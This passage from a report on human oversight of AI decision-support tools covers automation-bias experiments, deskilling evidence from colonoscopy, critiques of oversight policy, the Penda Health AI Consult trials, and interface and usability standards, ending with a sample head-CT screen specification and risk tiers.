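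Without the reviewer, 20 outputs would lead to wrong decisions. She catches 16 of these and misses 4, but she also needlessly overrides 98 correct outputs, which may create new errors. Assuming she repairs all 16 errors she catches, her review reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if fewer than 16 of the 98 needless overrides, or about 16%, end in a wrong decision.

The result therefore depends heavily on what happens after an override. If the scan goes to a second radiologist who nearly always makes the right diagnosis, the 98 false alarms mainly take extra time. But if the only choice is between "bleed" and "no bleed", rejecting a right answer means adopting a wrong one, so all 98 become errors and the total rises from 20 to 102. The arrangement could still be worthwhile, but only if the 16 errors she catches are on average more than six times as harmful as the 98 she adds (98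 divided by 16 is about 6.1).

The margin also shrinks as the tool improves. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and the overseer's rates stay the same, she catches 8 errors and overrides 99 correct outputs. She then does more harm than good if more than about 8% of those overrides lead to errors.

She could of course change her criterion. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. She should override when the evidence before her is more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one by at least this factor:

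β = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

If the stakes are equal on both sides, β is 980 ÷ 20, or 49. The overseer in the example acts on much weaker evidence, at a factor of about 1.6. If she moved to 49 without getting better at telling outputs apart, she would catch only about 4 of the 20 errors and override about 2 right outputs, on the theory's usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread. If every needless override produced an error, total errors would still fall, but only by about an eighth, from 20 to between 17 and 18. No other criterion would then reduce them more at her level of sensitivity.

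Telling staff to be more suspicious raises both hits and false alarms. To raise hits without raising false alarms, an organisation has to increase sensitivity. According to Gaube and colleagues, sensitivity depends on whether the relevant cues are available, whether overseers notice them and whether they interpret them correctly. For example, showing a manager the audio quality of each recording provides a cue that the manager would not get from being more suspicious.

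Tests of overseers have to count false alarms as well as hits, because someone who overrides everything has a perfect hit rate. In a small test, an overseer may catch every error, which gives an infinite d′ (the measure of how well she tells errors from correct outputs). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. An overseer who catches 5 out of 5 errors then gets a hit rate of 92%, which is a more sensible estimate from so few cases.

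All of these counts require knowing which outputs were wrong. For a head scan, later tests usually show this. Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, where there may be no agreed answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the provider of a hiring tool sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own benchmark of fairness, and raises the question of whether the employer's overseer would be bound by it. If the overseer applied a stricter benchmark, the same override could count as a hit by her standard and a false alarm by the provider's.

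### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is deferring to a tool more than its record justifies. Some deference is reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that someone working with a warning system should be quicker to act when it raises an alert and slower when it does not, to a degree that depends on how often the system is right. Automation bias is very hard to prove in a single case, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that expert testimony is the only viable method for now. It is easier to prove in experiments, because researchers can plant errors in the tool's advice.

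In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary medical resources. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

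The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, matters little here because the trial measured how doctors responded to errors that the researchers had written.

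The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than with no advice. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below baseline.

The doctors in Pakistan also resisted much of the bad advice. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases where its advice was sound, it must have reached the right diagnosis in roughly 60% of the cases with flawed advice. That rate would be too low for a hospital that relied on its doctors to catch every error, but it can be improved. A later trial by the same method, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points by placing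 accuracy cues next to the advice.

Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

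| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give a rough estimate of the radiologists' sensitivity (d′), or how well they could tell wrong suggestions from right ones. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and also departed from about 20% of the right ones, so their d′ was about zero. It was about 0.2 for the moderately experienced group and 0.8 for the very experienced. The calculation somewhat understates sensitivity because it counts a radiologist who replaced a wrong rating with another wrong one as having missed the error. Even so, the least experienced radiologists added almost nothing as a check, although they were free to overrule every suggestion.

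In both experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a good tool would be, in half of the cases in Pakistan and 30% of the later mammograms. This may have made the participants look better than they would in practice. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is reasonable to direct attention elsewhere when a tool is nearly always right. After a long period without bad consequences, people can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". But participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer, and doctors may take more care in practice.

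### Loss of skill

An overseer must be able to do at least some of the task without the tool, or she has nothing to check its output against. If regular use of the tool weakens that ability, oversight could deteriorate even if the interface, rules and staff stay the same.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the tool was introduced. The 19 doctors were highly experienced,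 with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Before they had the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The paper suggests that doctors who rely on a tool become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

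The drop in detection has other possible explanations. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the extra workload could have lowered detection. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. The drop was also largest in the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates were partly due to luck.

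In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested instead that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They argued that this "skill reallocation" becomes dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating, not conclusive.

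The largest later test did not find the deskilling effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between the before and after rates was not statistically significant after adjustment.

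The Norwegian study is not quite a failed replication, because its doctors had stopped using AI when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might appear during use and disappear afterwards. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital that uses a tool every day. Still, the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of skill less likely. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval excludes a fall in the odds of detection as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies measured different things.

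Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years in Japan, where doctors continued to use AI for some examinations. But Pedersen and colleagues observe that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. If so, a hospital that tracked only the adenoma detection rate could record an improvement while its doctors missed more cancers.

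For trainees, the question is whether they acquire the skill at all. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but their study covered only six endoscopists. On present evidence, routine use of AI may weaken clinicians' unaided performance while they keep using it, but nobody has shown that the effect lasts after they stop.

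### Green's case against oversight policies

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green drew on earlier evidence of this kind and analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which limit fully automated decisions or emphasise human discretion. As Sterz and colleagues summarise Green's objection, policymakers allow a risky tool on condition that a person oversees it, but there is little evidence that people can do so reliably. Overseers accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and remedies such as training or confidence scores have inconsistent effects. Requiring oversight therefore leaves much of the risk in place while making the tool appear acceptable.

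In many of these arrangements, an organisation buys a tool because it expects the tool to outperform its experts, then relies on the same experts to catch the tool's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The Polish profiling system fits this description well.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight, in which an organisation must produce evidence that people can oversee a tool before relying on them to do so.

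The evidence may be less bleak than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did identify the errors of automated systems, and others in which a better division of work helped. In one design, a classifier proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this made decisions more accurate than letting the person choose freely. But nobody reviews the cases in which the system is confident, so the design leaves the problem of confident errors unsolved.

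Another reply is that removing the overseer does not make a tool safer, since all 20 errors in the worked example would then go through. This is a good answer if the organisation would have used the tool anyway. Green's concern is that without an overseer to cite, the organisation might not have been allowed to use it, or might not have dared to. The disagreement is therefore partly about what governments and companies would do if the law did not accept a human reviewer as a safeguard, which experiments on doctors cannot settle.

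The AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management as well as human oversight. At least on paper, this weakens the charge that oversight is a substitute for a sound tool, but it doesn't meet the demand for evidence that oversight works. In the experiments, particular people failed to oversee particular tools. That is a reason to test each arrangement before relying on it, but it doesn't show that people can't oversee AI at all. Green's proposal is compatible with a legal duty of human oversight, and the draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias could be a step towards implementing the proposal if the test is demanding enough.

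### The strike on the school in Minab

Military targeting is a hard case because an error can kill many people within minutes. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A person formally made the decision to strike.

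The cause of the strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

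The three reported causes would be different failures of oversight. If the intelligence was out of date, the officer may have lacked epistemic access. Even a careful check against an old record would only have confirmed the target, and a more cautious officer would have had no more reason to reject the school than any other target. If someone ignored a warning, the necessary knowledge existed, but either it never reached a person with the power to stop the strike or that person failed to act on it. If the officer relied too heavily on AI, they could have discovered the mistake but trusted the system instead.

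The pace of the campaign does not show which explanation is correct either. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but several officers may have worked in parallel, and some targets may have been under review for weeks. To distinguish between the explanations, an investigation would have to establish what the approving officer saw, how long the officer had to consider it, how often officers had rejected other targets, and who received the warnings.

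## What the interface should show and allow

An overseer sees an AI system mostly through a screen, so the screen's design affects which errors she can notice and what she can do about them. The draft European standard has headings on interpreting, overriding and stopping a system, but these don't specify what a radiologist should see beside a head scan. A standard could require certain screen features, or it could require that overseers achieve certain results with the screen. Features are easier to inspect, but the same feature has helped people in some experiments and misled them in others, so for much of the interface, requiring features is not enough on its own.

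### Input data, limits and confidence

Standards should require the interface to include the information people need to check an output. The CT tool's screen should identify the patient, the scan time and the images analysed. The hiring tool should let the manager play the recording next to the score. An inspector can confirm in minutes that these features are present. If outdated intelligence did cause the strike on the school in Minab, a clearly displayed date on the target record might have given the officer a reason to doubt the record.

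The screen should also show when a case falls outside the conditions in which the system works reliably. The EDPS recommends that systems check for this themselves and alert a person. Its example is a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and the income an applicant declared. A general warning in a manual is much less useful, because the official would have to work out which applicants it applies to. A standard could require testers to measure how often the warning appears, for example by giving the CT tool scans with blurred or missing images.

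The EDPS also wants decision-support systems to provide confidence scores. A score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of scans scored 30% show a bleed. A tool that is well calibrated overall may still be inaccurate for one scanner or age group, so a hospital needs to check the scores against its own patients' diagnoses.

Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. In an early experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed the model more readily when its confidence was high, as they should. But their decisions were no more accurate overall, possibly because they knew too little to correct the model when its confidence was low. Doctors can often contribute more knowledge of their own, which may be why accuracy cues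 helped them in the trial of behavioural nudges.

A confidence display doesn't help when the system is confident and wrong. If it shows a 1% probability of bleeding for a patient who is bleeding, the radiologist has a good reason to look elsewhere.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help an overseer tell good advice from bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this on people who judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission test questions, helped by an AI about as accurate as they were. Advice with a confidence score improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further and made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

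Explanations did not protect clinicians much either. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference, which rounds to 2.3 points, could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The biased model's heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have exposed the bias, but most clinicians did not benefit from them.

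Explanations can help if they make advice easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong advice when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to verify. This suggests that an outline around a suspected bleed is a good explanation, because a radiologist can check the spot and reject a false alarm within seconds. The outline doesn't help with bleeds the tool misses, because the tool doesn't mark them. For the hiring tool, a list of 40 weighted factors might take longer to check than the recording.

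A standard that only required explanations could therefore make oversight worse. A better standard would require providers to test the interface with and without explanations, on both right and wrong outputs, and to show that the explanations help people catch more errors.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs require people to think before they can rely on advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. One group had to ask for the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third made a decision first and could then revise it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a provider that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might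 well reject the safer one. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

Making people decide first can also lead them to reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the tool less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. In signal detection terms, they seem to have shifted their criterion for accepting the tool's output without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Recording a provisional reading did not slow them down.

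In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues found little difference between the two orders. They randomised 70 clinicians working on diagnostic cases. Average accuracy was 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first, 82% for those who gave their own first, and 75% for those with conventional resources only. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 90%, so the trial provides little evidence about which order better protects people against bad advice.

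Even if recording a first reading does not improve the decision at hand, it also gives the hospital a continuous record of what its radiologists would have diagnosed without the tool. Once the true diagnoses are known, the hospital can see whether the advice helped and whether unaided readings are getting worse over the years. A standard could require the interface to include this step for cases that can wait. For urgent scans, the hospital would have to show that the step doesn't delay treatment.

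### Coloured alerts in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool used by the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, varies the strength of its alerts with the severity of the problem. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. When an officer finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, a language model reviews the record so far. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

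- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

The officer decides first and the tool comments afterwards. Penda had to work out much of this design by trial and error, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. In the first version, officers had to click for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. An early form of the second version had no green tick, so officers waited in case an alert was coming. Penda also tried running the review only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward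 to take back. At one stage, acknowledging a red alert triggered another review, which could produce a chain of pop-ups. An inspector working from a list of required features would probably have missed all these faults.

Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so 57 had it and 49 did not. Between 30 January and 18 April 2025 the two groups handled 39,579 visits (the abstract gives 39,849). A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3). By these figures, about 57% of visits without the tool had treatment errors, compared with about 49% with it, which suggests that the doctors had strict standards or the clinics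 had serious problems.

In the first month, treatment errors had been only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool left at least one red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as the other group, for whom the software logged alerts without displaying them. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and told each of them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%. The same traffic-light design thus had quite different effects depending on technical reliability and management, which can't be assessed from a screenshot.

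However, the rate of unresolved red alerts is a risky target. It rises when a clinician rightly rejects a bad alert and falls when a clinician changes a correct prescription to resolve an alert. Using it as a target would pressure clinicians to comply with the system they are supposed to check. A standard should count justified and unjustified rejections separately, even though this requires experts to review a sample.

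Korom and colleagues also compared the final colour of each part of the record with the doctors' ratings. The table gives the share of visits in which the doctors found an error.

| Part of the record | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

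The colours separated better decisions from worse ones in three of the four parts, but for tests they had no detectable relation to quality. Even for treatment, the doctors judged that a third of the visits with a green tick contained an error. A standard could require the provider to publish a table like this and to remove colours that show no relation to quality.

The study's results warrant caution. The doctors agreed with each other only slightly to moderately more than chance would produce (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). They rated notes rather than patients, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes may improve the notes more than the care. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model underlies the tool, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. Patients reported no significant difference in whether they felt better.

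### Later evidence on AI Consult

A larger test of patient outcomes followed from April to July 2025, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. The results make a benefit that large unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

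Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better with the tool. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases. The main problem therefore seems to have been that officers disregarded good advice, the opposite of automation bias. Every alert came with a reason, but this evidently was not enough to persuade them.

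The other problem is that officers can accept harmful advice, as records from the tool's earlier version show. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) the advice reached the final notes, although officers changed their notes in only 38% of visits overall. The tool fully removed a risk from the officer's original notes in 118 visits, about as many as had harmful advice.

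Penda's own audit of 100 cases from that version had found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, an audit of that size would find none only about once in 3,000 attempts. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different criteria, or the system or its use must have changed in between. A standard that required a provider to report its "rate of harmful alerts" would need to define harm and require someone independent of the provider to count the harmful alerts.

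Severity levels can also be wrong in individual cases. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose raised heart rate triggered a yellow alert. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, listened to his heart and heard a sign of a possible congenital defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. Yellow alerts are optional to read, so a busier officer might have missed this one.

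In the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a respiratory check. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible and the software did not record acknowledgements. Any standard could reasonably require a log of what the system generated, what appeared on the screen, and when the user opened it.

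### Controls and the overseer's task

An overseer needs to be able to reject an output, correct it, pause the system, ask for help and record a reason. Each control should change something outside the screen. The hiring manager's button for marking a score as wrong doesn't, which makes it a pseudo-option. A tester can check this by pressing every control and following its effects. Pausing the CT tool should stop new flags from reaching radiologists, and asking for help should send the case to a particular person, chosen under the escalation rules.

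Rejecting an output should take no more effort than accepting it, so the interface shouldn't require a written reason only for rejections. But reasons are valuable, since the provider would learn what to repair from a hundred rejections marked "movement in the scan". One solution is a short list of reasons for both choices, with optional free text.

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, describe a system that writes medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. If an instruction contradicts the recorded dose, for example, the system holds it back until a person has reviewed it. The reviewer can approve it, reject it or ask for changes, and the log links the decision to the sentence and the requirement concerned. Jerry and colleagues note that reviewers may also need plain language and accessible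 screens. They have not yet tested the design with users, so it shows that this kind of log is feasible, but not that it improves decisions.

Buttons also influence what people think their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops, each with three people with grading experience in computer science or psychology. Participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They worked on paper, with a sample solution and the AI's points.

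Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their result with the AI's. They later called this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. They preferred more selective approaches, such as checking answers with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to be weak, or checking students who had narrowly failed. One participant who looked for such students found this more satisfying than deducting points that the AI had wrongly awarded.

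In a second session, the groups designed their own screens on paper. All four added ways to sort or group the answers. Two groups left out the options to accept or reject each grade, because these had drawn them back into grading, and kept only a button to finish the task. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve considerations for designers, which the table groups by the model's five qualities.

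| Quality of the work | Considerations | Examples from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline students |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the role; feedback | Average certainty for each exercise; a display of how an intervention changes the results |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Saving answers for later; a choice of sorting criteria |
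| Relational | Relationship to other overseers, to the people affected and to the AI | Sharing odd answers with other tutors; comments for students; a chatbot |
| Tolerable | Manageable workload; separation of the person's tasks from the AI's | Progress figures; asking the AI to grade again instead of correcting it |

The considerations can conflict. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that giving a chatbot a human name might make the work less lonely but also make people trust it too much. They offer the list for reflection rather than as a set of rules.

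The study is a good source of designs to test but a weak basis for requirements, because its evidence is thin. The 12 participants were between 20 and 32 years old, had hardly used AI for grading and did the task once. Nobody tested whether overseers catch more errors with the new screens. Removing the "accept" button may suit someone who samples a tool's past decisions, but a radiologist has to sign a report for every patient. Without the button, the log also doesn't show whether anyone checked a grade, unless the software records which answers the overseer opened.

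### What existing usability standards settle

Standards for interfaces are much older than the AI Act. IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to describe the users and the setting, identify mistakes that could cause harm, improve the design through repeated tests, and finally have users carry out the hazardous tasks. It does not prescribe a screen layout or a general pass mark. A provider of the CT tool could use the same process and treat "the radiologist accepts a wrong result" as one of the hazardous situations.

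The usability standard might not lead providers to test how users respond to wrong outputs. It addresses *use errors*, in which something the user does or fails to do leads to a result that the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. A radiologist who reads the display correctly and believes a wrong result has arguably used the tool as intended. The provider might then record the event as a fault of the model, and the team that tests the interface might never consider it. An oversight standard could close this gap by requiring usability tests to include wrong outputs.

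Such tests also need more cases than usual. For conventional devices, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 participants from each user group, which is often enough to reveal a confusing button. Suppose 15 radiologists each see one scan with a bleed that the AI missed, and all of them catch it. The rate at which radiologists overlook such errors could still be as high as 18% at the upper 95% confidence limit (1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18). To bring that limit down to 3%, the provider would need about 100 independent successes without a failure.

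ISO 9241, a general series on how people interact with systems, defines usability by how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals in a particular setting. This definition carries over well to AI decision support, because a display that works for a specialist in a quiet reading room may fail for an emergency doctor at night. But satisfaction is a poor guide for oversight. All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered Penda's survey said the tool improved the quality of their care, yet the later trial found no significant effect on treatment failure.

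Aviation has the most specific rules on alerts. Certification rules for large aircraft in Europe and the US distinguish three levels by how soon the crew must act. A *warning* is red and requires the crew to respond immediately. A *caution* is amber or yellow and requires the crew to notice it immediately and respond later. An *advisory* requires the crew to notice it, may require them to respond later, and can be any colour except red or green. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The designer must also minimise false and nuisance alerts.

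Ranking alerts by urgency and reserving red for the top level would suit decision support. The CT tool might report a large bleed with only 40% confidence and an old, harmless one with 95%, but the large bleed should interrupt the radiologist. Hospitals already have their own rules for alarm sounds, so the provider could not simply copy the cockpit rules.

The meaning of an alert does not carry over so easily. A cockpit warning usually reports a condition that sensors have measured, and the crew responds with a set procedure. A flag on a scan is a prediction, and the radiologist must first decide whether it is true. If she treated it like an engine-fire warning, she would no longer be overseeing the system. The absence of an alert is also uncertain, as the errors behind Penda's green ticks show. Screens for such systems need to display error rates for both alerts and their absence.

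### A sample specification for the head-CT screen

Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 scans, 50 of which had a bleed. Of the 60 scans the tool flagged red, 40 had a bleed, as did 7 of the 90 it flagged yellow and 3 of the 850 it did not flag. The screen could then show that two in three scans with a red flag have a bleed, compared with about one in 13 with a yellow flag and about one in 280 with no flag. The specification below builds on this example. Its thresholds are illustrations, and a standards committee would have to set them based on tests and the harm at stake.

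| Part of the screen | Feature to inspect | Result to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Patient, scan time, scanner and images analysed; link to earlier scans | Radiologists notice at least 19 of 20 planted mismatches between patient and scan |
| Output | Outline that one key hides; the words "no bleed flagged", never "clear" | With the tool, radiologists find at least as many of the bleeds it misses as they do without it |
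| Confidence | Share of similar scans at this hospital that had a bleed | Red and yellow shares within 5 percentage points of later diagnoses; at most 1 bleed in 200 unflagged scans |
| Limits | Notice and no result if the scan is outside the tested range | Notice appears on at least 95% of planted unsuitable scans |
| Order | Outlines hidden until the radiologist records a first reading, except in emergencies | First reading adds at most 15 seconds to the median report |
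| Alerts | Red interrupts; yellow stays visible beside the report; no green | At least half of red flags correct; radiologists dismiss at most 5% of correct ones |
| Controls | Reject a flag, add a missed bleed, ask a colleague, pause the tool | Every control takes effect in the report and work list; rejecting takes no more steps than accepting |
| Record | What appeared and when, first and final readings, reason for the decision | An auditor can reconstruct 20 out of 20 sampled cases |

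The rule on order works less well if the tool moves flagged scans to the top of the work list. The radiologist then knows that a scan near the top probably has a flag, even while the outlines are hidden, so her first reading is not fully independent. Mixing in some unflagged scans would disguise the flags but could delay treatment for patients who are bleeding. For this tool the delay seems the greater danger, so the hospital should keep flagged scans at the top and treat first readings of them as partly influenced by the AI.

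A provider can demonstrate most of the features before it sells the tool. Many of the results depend on the hospital's own scanners, patients and staffing, so the hospital would have to measure them again after installation and whenever the provider changes the model.

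## Risk tiers

The thresholds in the sample specification for the head-CT screen would be excessive for software that books hospital appointments. Risk tiers rank uses by possible harm, so that a hospital can use its radiologists' time where mistakes would do the most harm. But "possible harm" combines several quantities, and existing schemes weight them so differently that the same tool may require human involvement in every decision under one scheme and in none under another.

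### What a tier combines

Five quantities recur, and the two running examples differ on most of them.

| Quantity | Head-CT tool | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Severity for one person | Death or brain damage after a missed bleed | A lost chance of a job |
| Likelihood of a wrong output | Varies with the scanner and the patients | Higher for recordings with poor audio |
| Reversibility | Often none once the brain is damaged | Good if someone notices in time |
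| Number of people affected | Usually one patient per error | Potentially everyone with a certain accent |
| Influence on the decision | Lower if the radiologist reads every image herself | High if the manager invites only the top of the ranking |

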